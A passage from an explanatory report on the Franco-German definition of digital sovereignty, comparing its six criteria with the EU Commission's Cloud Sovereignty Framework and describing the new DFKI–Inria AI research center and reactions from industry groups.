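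The two governments call on the European Commission to set the "highest protection standards" for the most sensitive data. These should include safeguards against cyberattacks and the extraterritorial effects of non-EU laws, as well as "mandatory usage of privacy-enhancing technologies", which limit what others can learn from data. For example, the hospital could encrypt the records and keep the key itself, so the provider would have nothing readable to hand over. This works well for storage, but a program that summarizes the records normally needs them decrypted.

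The word "mandatory" describes something the governments want from the Commission, and it has no effect until the Commission acts. It is still stronger than the rest of the text, which consists mostly of suggestions. The governments do not define which data are the most sensitive, how strong the protection should be or which technologies would qualify.

The Commission had already proposed some of this. According to Inside Global Tech, even the lowest level of the planned law would require providers to the public sector to keep customer data in the EU. At the second level, a provider under foreign control would need legal, technical and organizational measures to prevent access from its home country. As worded, the request in 3.4 could be a call for something stricter or simply support for the proposal.

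### 3.5 Substitutability and interoperability

The fifth dimension is about lock-in. Systems should let users change provider and technology "within reasonable time and financial expenditure", so that they do not become dependent on a single state or company. This applies to European suppliers too, because a German company can also raise its prices or go bankrupt.

Much of this dimension is about design. A modular system has parts that a customer can replace separately, and open interfaces let parts from different makers work together. After the US order, a company that had written Fable 5 into every step of a program would have had to rewrite a lot of code on 13 June. With a modular design, it could have connected another model in one place and then checked whether the results were still good enough. Checking might take longer than connecting the model, since models respond differently to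 the same instructions.

The most clear-cut criterion is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software, because a supplier either provides one or does not. If a component has a security flaw or its maker stops supporting it, the customer can look up which products contain it. The governments want the list to be complete and traceable and to cover interfaces as well as code. Including interfaces would be useful for AI, because a model that runs on someone else's servers is not a component of the customer's software and might otherwise be missing from the list. The Commission's proposal would make an SBOM mandatory for cloud providers at the second level of assurance.

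But a customer could learn from an SBOM that a program depends on one American component and still have no way to replace it. The governments therefore also include migration paths, the use of several vendors, and technical, economic and legal "exit concepts". For the town hall, an exit concept would cover how to get its letters back in a usable format, who pays for the move and how long the old supplier has to help.

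The governments say open source "can and should play an important role", but they do not require it. Fermigier, who wanted a firmer commitment, still welcomes the separate dimension for substitutability. He compares the scheme with JOTED, a framework he proposed in September 2025 with five dimensions: jurisdictional, operational, technical, economic and data. He says the governments kept these five almost unchanged and separated substitutability from the technical one. The resemblance is strong for data and economics but weaker for 3.2, since none of his five headings is obviously about research and skills.

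### 3.6 Infrastructure resilience

Infrastructure can fail without any foreign government being involved. Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects the traffic of many websites, had an outage on the day of the Berlin summit in November 2025. According to heise online, Macron took it as proof that Europe needed to agree on security mechanisms. European companies can have outages too, so European ownership alone would not have helped, but having several independent suppliers might have.

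The governments want diversified supply chains for IT components, enough trained staff and security suited to each application. They also want powerful networks, secure and sustainable energy, and more computing capacity for AI, cloud services and quantum computing. Europe starts from a weak position in cloud services. The Commission estimates that EU providers' share of the European market fell from about 29% in 2017 to around 15% by 2022, according to Inside Global Tech.

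The last item, access to space, covers satellite communication, navigation and Earth observation. Its main example is IRIS², the EU's planned communication satellite network. In July the Franco-German Ministerial Council called for timely service from IRIS² and an adequate share of the radio frequencies around 2 GHz, so that the satellites can connect directly to devices. A resilient network needs satellites in orbit, a frequency free of other users, and customers who will help pay for it.

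In the opening sentence of 3.6, the English and French versions differ on two points that could affect a decision:

- **Control:** Critical IT infrastructure will be under "domestic control" in English, which could mean European control. The French text has *contrôle national*, which sounds more like control by each country.
- **Origin:** In English, the infrastructure will in future rely primarily on solutions "from EU Member States". In French it will rely on solutions *basées dans l'UE*, based in the EU, without the words "in future".

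Amazon's German cloud is based in the EU but does not come from an EU company. It would qualify more easily under the French wording, even though France is usually stricter than Germany about American providers. The difference in wording is more likely an unintended result of translation than a sign of a hidden dispute, but whoever turns the text into law will have to choose between the two versions.

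### What the governments exclude

The joint paper excludes defense and national security. The governments point out that the EU treaty leaves these areas to the member states and that they need separate rules. This rules out an army's command network, but the boundary is less clear elsewhere. One criterion in 3.2 is competent staff "particularly in the area of security and defence industrial key technologies", and 3.5 mentions NATO standards. A complete separation would also be difficult because many companies sell the same cloud service to defense and education ministries.

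A private organization can be sovereign under the definition, but it gives private buyers no new duties. The governments write that they "by no means" want to impose conditions on private purchasing, and offer the criteria as a voluntary toolbox for companies that want to assess their dependencies.

Because of the promise of no additional public spending, a ministry that wants to apply the criteria to a purchase has to cover any extra cost of the sovereign option through the normal budget process and show that the expense is proportionate and cost-efficient. Yet the governments write in 3.3 that a European ecosystem "requires strategic state investment", and the data centers and networks in 3.6 will be expensive. They leave the funding for all this to later budgets.

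Finally, the conditions in 3.1 apply only as far as they are compatible with the EU's trade commitments, especially free trade agreements. If such an agreement gives a foreign country's companies the right to compete for a public contract, a buyer could not exclude them just because of where they are headquartered. The joint paper's strictest criterion may therefore apply differently depending on the country and the contract.

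### What they leave undefined

Several important terms have no definition. The governments want to reduce "critical dependencies" but give no test for when a dependency is critical. According to BMDS, the new Franco-German forum is supposed to develop a common framework for assessing them. "Reasonable" time and expense in 3.5 could mean a weekend for an email system and five years for a tax administration. Some criteria are also circular, because they define sovereignty in terms of sovereign data centers or sovereign technology.

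The largest gap concerns trusted partner states, because the governments name none and do not specify who would choose them. They describe such partners as countries that respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law and meet basic standards of data protection. Partners must also meet "our requirements for digital sovereignty", which the governments do not list separately. The headquarters criterion adds "risk-based conditions". The French version makes slightly clearer that these rest on a risk assessment, but neither version specifies who would carry it out.

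The Commission's proposal is much more specific about foreign providers at its third level. The country concerned would need an EU decision recognizing its data protection as adequate. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the country's authorities must not be able to use control over a provider to gain unlawful access to non-personal data or interrupt a service. The country must also not prevent the provider from supplying cutting-edge technology, and must give EU companies equivalent access to its public contracts for cloud services.

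After its order of 12 June, the United States would probably struggle to meet some of these conditions. Its status under the joint paper is harder to predict, because the paper's general description of a trusted partner covers democracy, the rule of law and data protection, but not whether a country has ever cut off a service.

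## How the criteria would be applied to a purchase

A town hall that used the six dimensions to buy an AI service would have to compare products, few of which do well on all six. In the "Application logic" section of the text BMDS published, the governments say that buyers can give the dimensions different weights and that sovereignty should count for more as the risk rises. They also say that strengths in one dimension can offset deficits in another, "depending on the context".

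The governments want requirements to match how critical a product is and, where necessary, how critical each component is. This rule is the easiest to defend. If a foreign agency reads a resident's complaint about garbage collection, the harm is small, but a hospital that used the same program for patient records would have a serious problem. The hospital could therefore set strict conditions for the system that stores its records and very few for the program that lays out its newsletter. This is meant to keep costs and paperwork in proportion to the risk.

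Offsetting a weakness with a strength is harder to justify. Some offsetting is unavoidable, because a buyer who accepted no weaknesses would have very little to choose from. But it only makes sense if the strength reduces the same risk as the weakness creates, and the governments do not distinguish the cases where it does from those where it doesn't. A good exit plan partly makes up for a foreign owner, since the customer can leave if the owner's government interferes, whereas a large European workforce doesn't stop a foreign court from demanding the data.

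The governments also leave open how requirements should rise with risk. A buyer could give a dimension more weight, but a product that scored badly on it could still make up for that with good scores on other dimensions. The buyer could instead set a minimum score for the dimension, which would exclude any product that fell below it. The governments mention weights but not minimum scores.

### An invented example

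The services and scores in this example are invented. A town hall is choosing between two AI services that summarize residents' letters, and it scores each from 0 to 4 on every dimension. One belongs to a US company, is easy to adapt and runs in several European data centers. The other has a European owner and most of its staff in the EU, but it stores everything in its own format, which makes it hard to leave. For criterion 3.4, the town hall must use its own judgment because the governments left the Commission to set the standard.

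| Dimension | American service | European service |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Implementing and enforcing | 1 | 4 |
| 3.2 Designing, deploying and using | 4 | 2 |
| 3.3 Economic value creation | 2 | 4 |
| 3.4 Protection of data | 2 | 3 |
| 3.5 Substitutability and interoperability | 3 | 1 |
| 3.6 Infrastructure resilience | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

With equal weights, both services average 16 ÷ 6, or 2.67. If the town hall is mostly worried about foreign governments and counts 3.1 and 3.4 twice, the weights add up to 8. The American service then gets (2 × 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 × 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 8, or 2.38, and the European service gets 2.88. A town hall that had just been through a long outage and an expensive change of supplier might double 3.5 and 3.6 instead, which would swap the two scores.

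| Rule | American service | European service | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.67 | 2.67 | Tie |
| 3.1 and 3.4 count double | 2.38 | 2.88 | European |
| 3.5 and 3.6 count double | 2.88 | 2.38 | American |
| Minimum of 2 on 3.1 | Excluded | 2.67 | European |
| Minimum of 2 on 3.5 | 2.67 | Excluded | American |
| Minimum of 2 on every dimension | Excluded | Excluded | Neither |

Nothing in the joint paper forbids any of these rules. It sets no weights, scale or minimum scores, so the outcome depends heavily on who chooses them and who gives the scores. With equal weights, one extra point on one dimension raises the average by 0.17, so an official who thought the American company's encryption deserved a 3 would have broken the tie.

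The example is deliberately balanced, and many real choices would depend less on the weights. If one service were clearly better on five of the six dimensions, few weightings would change the result, although a required minimum score on the sixth still could. EU procurement rules also generally require public buyers to publish their weights before bids come in, so an official cannot adjust them after seeing the bids. However, an official who knows the market can often guess who will bid and how they will score.

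In BMDS's press release, Wildberger promised "clear criteria" (*klare Kriterien*). Many of them clearly identify topics for a buyer to ask about, but they don't determine the outcome of an assessment. The lack of weights is understandable, since a single set would hardly suit both a town hall and a hospital, but the governments could have published a few sample sets for different levels of risk. In its response to the joint paper, eco called practical implementation crucial.

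### Criteria that cannot score a product

Some criteria, such as a leading scientific ecosystem or citizens' digital literacy, describe a society rather than a product. The town hall could give both services the same score on these. Their order would stay the same, but a high shared score could lift a weak product over a minimum. Leaving these criteria out would be more sensible, although that can also affect the result. If the town hall decided that 3.2 was mostly about society and dropped the whole dimension, the American service would lose one of its two best scores and average 2.4, while the European one would average 2.8. Whoever compiles the planned catalogue of sovereign solutions will have to make the same kind of decision.

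### The Commission's numbers

The European Commission published a numerical scheme, the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), eight months before the joint paper. It was part of a tender for cloud services for the EU's own institutions and agencies, worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework has eight objectives, each with a fixed weight. The last column of this table is only a rough match because the two schemes divide the subject differently.

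| Objective | Weight | Closest dimensions in the joint paper |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 3.1, 3.3 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 3.1, 3.4 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 3.4 |
| Operational | 15% | 3.2, 3.5 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 3.5, 3.6 |
| Technology | 15% | 3.5 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 3.4, 3.6 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 3.6 |

Each bid goes through two assessments. The buyer starts by giving it a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for every objective:

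- SEAL-0: non-EU parties have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties still have exclusive control.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but non-EU parties have indirect control and material dependencies remain.
- SEAL-3: non-EU parties have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: control is entirely European, with no critical dependency on anyone outside the EU.

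These levels are separate from the four assurance levels in the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which Warso and Irion (2026) examine in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*.

The buyer sets a minimum level for each of the eight objectives and rejects any bid that falls below one of them. It gives each remaining bid a Sovereignty Score out of 100. To calculate the score, the buyer divides the bidder's points on each objective by the maximum possible and multiplies the result by the objective's weight, then adds up the eight figures. For example, supply chain has a weight of 20, so a bidder with half the available points gets 10. The score counts toward the bid's mark for quality.

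According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, the assurance level takes precedence over the score, and a bid's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. If the town hall borrowed this rule, both of its services would be at level 1, because each has one score of 1. If it also required at least level 2, it would have no supplier. The Commission restricts offsetting much more than the French and German governments do, since a bidder's strengths help only after it has met every minimum.

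Legal sovereignty has half the weight of supply chain. The Commission explains that its procurement procedure already contained significant legal and security safeguards. A town hall that copied the weights into a tender without those safeguards would underweight the legal risk.

CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objected to having a score at all. In *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (CISPE, 2025), it compared sovereign services to organic food, which cannot be 75% organic. It argued that a provider without European ownership could make up the points through investment or by taking part in EU schemes. This is right about the score alone, since a bidder with zero on the legal objective and full marks elsewhere would get 90 out of 100. But such a bidder should fail the minimum level before anyone compares scores. CISPE's objection is stronger against the joint paper, which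 allows offsetting and has no minimum. CISPE also promotes its own label for sovereign clouds, so it isn't a neutral judge of a rival scheme.

PPC Land, a trade site for online marketing, makes a different criticism in *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence*. The article notes that the framework lets the buyer set the minimum, and warns that a SEAL-2 provider could then beat a fully sovereign European one on points. It is right about the minimum, but a SEAL-2 provider is less likely to beat one at SEAL-4. The same answers determine both the level and the score, so a bidder at the top level on every objective should have close to full marks. A SEAL-2 bidder could more easily beat a SEAL-3 bidder. The overall level depends on the weakest objective, so a bidder with one weak result and seven excellent ones might outscore a bidder that was merely good at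 everything.

### What happened in the tender

The Commission set the minimum at SEAL-2 and awarded four contracts in April 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), three of the winners reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a group led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom. The fourth, a group led by Belgium's Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It includes S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud, and relies partly on Google's technology, which only EU companies operate.

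The choice of minimum mattered as much here as in the invented example. A minimum of SEAL-3 would have excluded the Proximus group, and SEAL-4 would have excluded all four winners. The Commission presented the result as evidence that non-European technology can meet the minimum under strict conditions, while CISPE would presumably take it as evidence that the minimum was too low. CISPE had also predicted that most European providers would score lower than giant foreign cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. The Commission announced levels but not scores, though European companies led all four winning groups.

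The Commission's guidance, published on 1 June, eleven days before the US order, lists what each SEAL level requires. At SEAL-2, a provider that loses access to the underlying foreign technology can keep its service running but gets no more updates or security patches. The customer also has "limited exposure to export control-type measures". At SEAL-3, the provider guarantees continuity and the member states have no exposure to export controls. Fable 5 would probably not have got past SEAL-1, since Anthropic had exclusive control of the model.

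The guidance also includes lessons from the tender. The Commission found that SEAL-4 is not a useful level today, because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware, and suggested relaxing the requirements at least temporarily. Checking bidders' self-declarations also took considerable effort. The questionnaire had 43 questions, although the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), published with the guidance, mentions 48 criteria. Bidders had to answer 19 of the questions separately for every technical layer, such as storage and networks. A town hall with two IT specialists probably can't manage this workload, though a directorate-general can. The Commission offers a calculator with ready-made answers and points, and buyers may change the points.

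### Other buyers

The Commission encourages public and private organizations to use the framework, but it had been little used when the joint paper came out. In May 2026, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) noted that it had been applied to only one large procurement. Sovereignty requirements in general are more widespread. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, lists recent purchases by the Danish state railway DSB, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters. The article doesn't link any of them to the Commission's framework.

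The Dutch government has taken up the framework most explicitly. In Programma NDS Cloud's *Verkenning Overheidsbrede Soevereine Clouddiensten* (2026), a note dated 11 June, officials use it to assess a government-wide cloud service and report that they are preparing a decision to adopt it across the public sector. They also use its levels to describe what an application needs. For example, a digital workplace at SEAL-3 must run on a cloud service that reaches at least SEAL-3.

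Dutch officials want the government-wide cloud to reach SEAL-4, the level the Commission had just found unrealistic. The sixty-nine companies and other market participants that joined talks with the program broadly agreed that full autonomy does not exist, especially in hardware. The supporting study, Gartner's *Verkenning Soevereine Cloud* (2026), leaves physical hardware out of its technical analysis, which may be why the goal seemed achievable. The Dutch government has meanwhile signed a framework agreement with STACKIT, which reached SEAL-3 in the Commission's tender.

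## The DFKI–Inria center: structure, program and funding

On 18 June 2026, DFKI and Inria agreed to found a center that should help build new services, giving town halls more to choose from. At the signing, the center consisted of little more than an agreement, a list of planned activities and a web address.

DFKI describes the center as open and binational. The two institutes are its founders, and universities, AI research clusters, companies and public administrations, including some from other countries, can join its projects. DFKI also promises a "permanent, institutionalized structure", which would be the main change from the previous six years, when the partnership consisted largely of separate fixed-term projects.

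The institutes want to set up dedicated offices at their existing sites in Germany and France rather than build a new campus, but they have not announced which sites. Saarbrücken is a good guess for the German side, since Deutschlandfunk's photograph of the signing includes Philipp Slusallek, who runs DFKI's site there, and the Saarland official.

DFKI didn't announce a legal form either. If the center becomes a separate organization, it can hire people, sign contracts and own patents. If it remains a cooperation agreement, DFKI and Inria will have to do these things themselves and agree each time on who does what.

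The research agenda is also fairly open. Dorothee Bär, the German research minister, said the center would work on secure and trustworthy AI in line with European standards, which is a broad description. Older plans are more specific. In their 2020 memorandum, DFKI and Inria chose AI for industry, AI infrastructure, cybersecurity, human-robot collaboration and wearable devices. In their 2025 annex, the research ministries (BMFTR and MESR) suggest joint work on subjects including specialized reasoning models, AI for scientific discovery, AI chips and AI that uses few resources. The center could not work on all of these at once, so someone will have to set priorities.

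### The Project Factory and its companies

The core of the center is the "Project Factory", which is meant to turn joint research into prototypes and software. Research projects often end with a few papers and a program that only its author can run. Someone then has to make the program reliable, test it with real users and write instructions, but researchers get little credit for this work. A permanent team that did it for successive projects could be quite useful.

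DFKI hasn't explained how the Factory will choose projects, who will work in it or when it will drop a project that isn't working. *DFKI und Inria gründen deutsch-französisches Zentrum für KI*, in the trade magazine Elektroniknet, summarizes the Factory's purpose as getting research into marketable applications faster. A marketable application requires much more than a prototype. A prototype of the clerk's summarizing program might handle a hundred test letters well, but the town hall would also need security updates, training and someone to call when the program stops working.

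Firms from both countries will get "direct access" to projects so they can develop applications for manufacturing, health and mobility and bring them to market quickly. Access could mean joining a project from the start, testing a prototype or buying a license at the end. The difference matters to a small company, which may be able to afford a license but not to pay two engineers for three years. DFKI also doesn't say whether the German subsidiary of an American group would count as a German company.

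The choice of sectors follows the institutes' existing work. DFKI lists nine joint projects with Inria. One is about planning made-to-order production along a supply chain, another about using speech, video and body signals to classify psychiatric disorders, and a third about helping machines find their way through crowded streets. Others deal with farm robots and sign language. At VivaTech, DFKI and Inria exhibited the sign-language project, RoGSiLT, which is meant to translate in both directions between written or spoken language and German or French Sign Language. Its researchers have to create much of their own training data because few collections pair signed videos with matching text.

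### Exchanges, summer schools and the think tank

The center will also run researcher exchanges, joint summer schools and "bilateral career paths". The career paths are harder to organize than the summer schools because many of Inria's permanent researchers are French civil servants, while DFKI's researchers work for a company that relies on project grants. DFKI hasn't published any terms for moves between the institutes, such as salary, pension and whether researchers could return to their old posts.

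The last part is a scientific think tank that will make recommendations on the social effects of AI, try to improve public understanding of it, and advise politicians and companies on regulation, ethics and standards. Researchers who build AI systems know things about them that officials don't, so their advice could be valuable. But the same center will also develop products with companies that have to follow the rules. The think tank therefore needs some protection from these companies, such as the right to publish without their approval, and DFKI has not described any.

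### NEARBY

Two earlier projects give a better idea of what DFKI and Inria do together than the plans for the center do. One of them, NEARBY, is about brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines with brain signals. The researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp. For example, a patient in rehabilitation might wear an exoskeleton, a motorized frame around the arm, whose motor starts when the interface detects that the patient is about to move.

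This works much better in a laboratory than in everyday settings such as a kitchen. EEG signals are noisy, differ between people and change with each person's physical or mental state. Each user therefore has to calibrate the system, which takes a long time, especially with the usual gel electrodes. The long-term goal is an interface with dry electrodes that works all day without recalibration.

According to DFKI's *NEARBY*, the plan has three steps:

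1. **Data:** Record EEG from many people, over long periods and under different conditions, in a standard way.
2. **Algorithms:** Use the recordings to develop programs that remove noise and still work when the signals change.
3. **Demonstrations:** Run the programs in software and on specialized chips, and test them with a robot that works alongside a person and with an exoskeleton.

DFKI's teams in Bremen and Saarbrücken work with Inria's center in Bordeaux. A joint project makes sense because a program trained on recordings from one laboratory may learn that laboratory's peculiarities. With recordings from several sites, the researchers can check whether the program works elsewhere. They also want to publish the database for other groups to use.

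The project began in December 2023 and runs until the end of February 2027. Its results so far are modest. In January 2026, Maurice Rekrut, one of the project's two leaders at DFKI, announced a talk on preliminary findings while the team was still collecting data (Rekrut, 2026, *Investigating Variability in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*). By April, DFKI's project page listed two papers, both from 2025. One examined how speaking aloud affects a program's ability to classify EEG signals. The other, from a student conference, compared models for predicting movement across different people.

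A third paper funded by the project, *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles* (2026), is closer to everyday use. "Asynchronous" means that the program has to detect, without a cue, when someone is about to move. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, so a burst of noise that causes an error in one of them is less likely to start the motor. The researchers put their data in a public repository.

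These are useful steps, but they fall well short of a device a patient could take home. DFKI's page includes no results from the robot or exoskeleton tests, and its list of papers may leave out work by Inria's team.

### FAIRe

FAIRe is about running AI on devices with little memory, computing power or electricity, such as a car's driver assistance system or a service robot. These devices can't always send their data to a large model in the cloud, because they may have no connection underwater or in space, and a household may not want its robot to send video to a data center. DFKI's *Resource-aware Edge AI enables AI applications on mobile devices* describes how the researchers want to make the programs small enough to run on the device itself.

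One method is quantization, which stores each of a model's weights with less precision. A model with 10 million weights takes up 40 megabytes if each weight uses 32 bits, but only 10 megabytes at 8 bits. The smaller model usually runs faster and uses less energy. The rounding can make its answers worse, so engineers have to test how much precision they can remove.

The researchers also want to simplify the model's structure, reorganize its calculations and run them on efficient hardware. One option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Another is a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor executes.

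These improvements depend on each other. A smaller model saves little if the compiler, the program that translates it for the chip, handles it badly. FAIRe therefore covers the algorithms, the compiler and the hardware. DFKI brought in several of its research departments, and DFKI's *FAIRe* names the Inria teams Taran, Cash and Corse as partners. For their case study, the researchers chose a robot that helps a person with particular tasks over a long period and keeps learning as the situation changes. They planned to base the demonstrator partly on an existing robotic arm.

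FAIRe's funding ran from 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2026, so the project should now be over. DFKI's two descriptions of it contain no results. The most useful results would be how much smaller and faster the models became, how much accuracy they lost, and whether the robot could learn without using the cloud.

FAIRe and NEARBY would be natural first candidates for the Project Factory, since one project's grant has just ended and the other's will end in a few months. Neither institute has announced such a plan. The two projects also show that DFKI and Inria could work together without a center, so the center will have to add something. The most obvious possibility is a way to continue the work after a grant ends.

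### Who pays

DFKI and Inria have not published a budget, staff count or computing capacity for the center. The two research ministers attended the signing, but DFKI reported no grant from either. The center may have no large budget of its own and apply for money project by project.

NEARBY and FAIRe followed that pattern. The German research ministry paid for DFKI's part of NEARBY and also funded FAIRe. The two grants have consecutive numbers, which suggests the ministry handled them together. DFKI names no French sponsor for either project, so Inria may have paid its own researchers out of its regular subsidy.

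The best public guide to the scale of Franco-German funding is the 29 projects from the joint calls of 2020 and 2022, which shared about €25 million. NEARBY and FAIRe were not among them. The list of funded projects in DLR Projektträger's *zur Deutsch-Französischen Kooperation auf dem Gebiet der Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)*, from a German agency that manages research grants, divides them into two types:

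| Type of project | First call | Second call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutions only | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Research institutions and companies | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| **Total** | **20** | **9** | **29** |

Projects of the second type had a "2+2" format, with partners from research and business in both countries. Their subjects included rail traffic, handwriting lessons and the detection of bacteria on people's hands. Companies took part in fewer than half of the projects from the first call but in two-thirds of those from the second. The center's promise of company access therefore continues the ministries' existing funding of projects that involve business.

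The average project received about €860,000. If four partners shared that equally, each would get around €215,000, which would pay for roughly one researcher for two or three years. That is a reasonable sum for testing an idea, but not for turning it into a product and maintaining it. The whole €25 million, spread over two calls and many institutions, is about 8% of what Inria alone spent in 2024.

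The split between the two calls is less certain. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that the first call would support 21 projects with €12 million. The German list has one project fewer, possibly because one dropped out before it started. ActuIA's figures would leave about €13 million for the nine projects of the second call, more than twice as much per project. Either the second call's projects did receive much more, or ActuIA's figure left out some of the first call's funding.

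The center's access to computing power is just as uncertain. Neither DFKI nor Inria owns JUPITER in Jülich or Alice Recoque in France, the two supercomputers that the ministries may link. Their researchers might get time on the machines, but neither institute has announced a reserved share for the center. How much this matters depends on what the center decides to build, because small models like those in FAIRe need much less computing than the models that companies such as Anthropic train.

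### Progress by December 2026

According to DFKI's timetable, the institutes would begin setting up the center's structures and offices in July 2026 and start the first programs late in the year. Deutschlandfunk reported only that they would build up the center by the end of the year. DFKI's timetable is safer to rely on, since a first summer school or research project could begin long before the rest of the center was ready.

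As of early December, there is no public report that an office has opened or a program has started. This is weak evidence of a delay, because "late 2026" still has a few weeks left and research institutes don't always announce when staff move into an office. Without such reports, nobody outside the two institutes can yet judge whether the center works.

The center has no publicly named director either. Antonio Krüger and Bruno Sportisse lead the founding institutes, but each already has a large organization to run. At DFKI, Slusallek coordinates relations with Inria, and Anselm Blocher coordinates Franco-German AI cooperation day to day. Slusallek and Blocher are plausible candidates for a role in the center, though DFKI lists them only in their existing jobs.

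### The July declaration and the AI safety institutes

When the Franco-German Ministerial Council met on 17 July, a month after the signing, the governments mentioned DFKI and Inria in half a sentence, alongside HIPOBAT, a joint project on high-performance batteries. They did not name the new center or offer it any funding. They promised to extend such cooperation to other EU member states, which is consistent with the center's openness to outside partners but could also mean a few more research projects with, for example, a Dutch university.

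The governments put this passage under innovation. Their section on digital sovereignty and AI covers a different project, the European Frontier AI initiative, and does not mention DFKI or Inria. The governments promised computing power, talent, research and investment for the initiative. They planned to set up separate entities to run it and expected a third country to join before the end of the summer.

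The governments also agreed in July that their AI safety institutes, France's INESIA (the national institute for AI evaluation and security) and Germany's DE-AISI, would cooperate. This agreement is separate from the center, which also joins a French and a German AI institute. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes DE-AISI as newly established and reports that the deal, signed at the council, also involves ministries from the two countries.

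AI safety institutes study the risks of AI systems and how to test for them. When a new model comes out, they might check whether users can get around its safeguards or use it to attack a hospital's computers. Researchers at the DFKI–Inria center might use the same model to build a prototype for the hospital. Under the July agreement, INESIA and DE-AISI will share good practices, knowledge and expertise. The governments did not give the two institutes a Project Factory or the job of helping companies bring products to market.

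There is some overlap in France, where Inria is one of the existing public bodies that make up the INESIA network. An Inria researcher could therefore work on a prototype with DFKI and later help evaluate AI models for the French state. They would be well placed to pass on what they had learned, but should probably not evaluate their own prototype.

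## Three views of what digital sovereignty should require

DFKI and Inria have released too little about their center for anyone to debate it in detail, but the joint paper drew detailed, mostly favorable responses the day it came out. CNLL, the French association of open-source software companies, praised it for favoring European suppliers, while the German internet industry association eco praised it for keeping Europe open to foreign partners. Both groups could cite passages in the paper, but they would give the town hall different advice about an American cloud.

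The most heated arguments are about the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June, rather than the Franco-German definition. They are relevant to the definition because the two governments, like the Commission, had to decide what a customer should demand of a supplier. Some commentators want European ownership and open source. Others want requirements that a supplier from any country could meet. The two governments want a mixture that becomes stricter as the risk rises.

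### European ownership and open source

CNLL's allies include APELL, which brings together open-source business associations from several European countries, and EuroStack, a group of European technology suppliers. They hold that control comes from ownership and the right to modify the code.

Ownership matters to them because a foreign government can give orders to a company under its authority, whatever the company has promised its customers. The right to modify code protects customers if a supplier, even a European one, raises its prices, neglects a product or sells itself to an American competitor. If the town hall's summarizing program is open source, the town hall can hire another firm to maintain the code after such a sale, whereas a proprietary program would leave it dependent on the new owner.

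They also argue on economic grounds that European suppliers need large customers before they can become large themselves, and that the state is the obvious candidate. In a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, an entrepreneur from EuroStack told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe has "neither a technical problem nor a supply problem". In his account, European companies have the skills but are too small and don't match what buyers expect. His own company, Probabl, is a spin-off of Inria and builds on open-source software with almost four billion downloads. Open-source downloads are usually free, so they bring in little revenue by themselves.

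Fermigier, co-chair of CNLL, found much of this in the joint paper. He reads the headquarters criterion in 3.1 as government approval of "European preference", the principle that buyers should favor European suppliers, and says its wording is exactly what CNLL, APELL and EuroStack had been defending. He also finds open source and open standards in three of the six dimensions, which he calls unprecedented for a Franco-German text of this kind. He thinks the paper addresses skilled jobs, the location of research and access to space, which he says the Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework covers only weakly.

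His list of omissions is just as long. He objects most strongly to the rule that strengths can offset weaknesses, because he thinks it allows "sovereignty washing", the marketing of a dependent service as a sovereign one. His examples are S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a French company that offers Microsoft's cloud services. Either could offset its legal dependence on the United States with good marks for European jobs. He is right that nothing in the joint paper prevents this, although a buyer could refuse to accept that offset.

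Fermigier also wanted "Open Source first" to be an enforceable requirement, but the governments did not adopt it. In the press release introducing the text, BMDS promises the "consistent use" (*konsequenten Einsatz*) of open-source solutions, which on its own would suggest that the governments had accepted CNLL's demand.

The governments do not mention splitting public contracts into lots, a less well-known omission that Fermigier considers the most damaging to open-source companies. When a ministry replaces its office software, it often signs one big contract with an integrator, a company that installs and connects other companies' products. The integrator can take open-source software for free and keep most of the money, leaving little for the people who write and maintain it. Fermigier wants public buyers to create one lot for the European developer's subscription and support and another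 for the integration.

He also complains that the paper came too late. Most of its ideas had been public since autumn 2025, and in the meantime the Commission had adopted its own package. He says the Commission made three significant retreats between the draft that circulated in late May and the final text, and he blames American technology lobbyists and diplomats. He gives no evidence for this in his commentary. But his complaint about the timing is reasonable, since France and Germany would have had more influence on the Commission's proposal before it came out.

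### The quarrel with Cigref

The French group Cigref, which represents large companies that buy digital technology, is CNLL's most direct opponent. Fermigier quotes a recent Cigref note that calls sovereignty an exclusive power of the state that "cannot be attributed" to a technical object, a supplier or a private company. The joint definition contradicts this by including private organizations. According to Fermigier, Cigref has since confirmed that its members consider these parts of the Franco-German text irrelevant to them.

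Fermigier calls the gap between this position and reality "vertiginous". He argues that most of the estimated €264 billion Europeans spend each year on American software and cloud services comes from companies like Cigref's members, so Europe cannot become sovereign through public purchasing alone.

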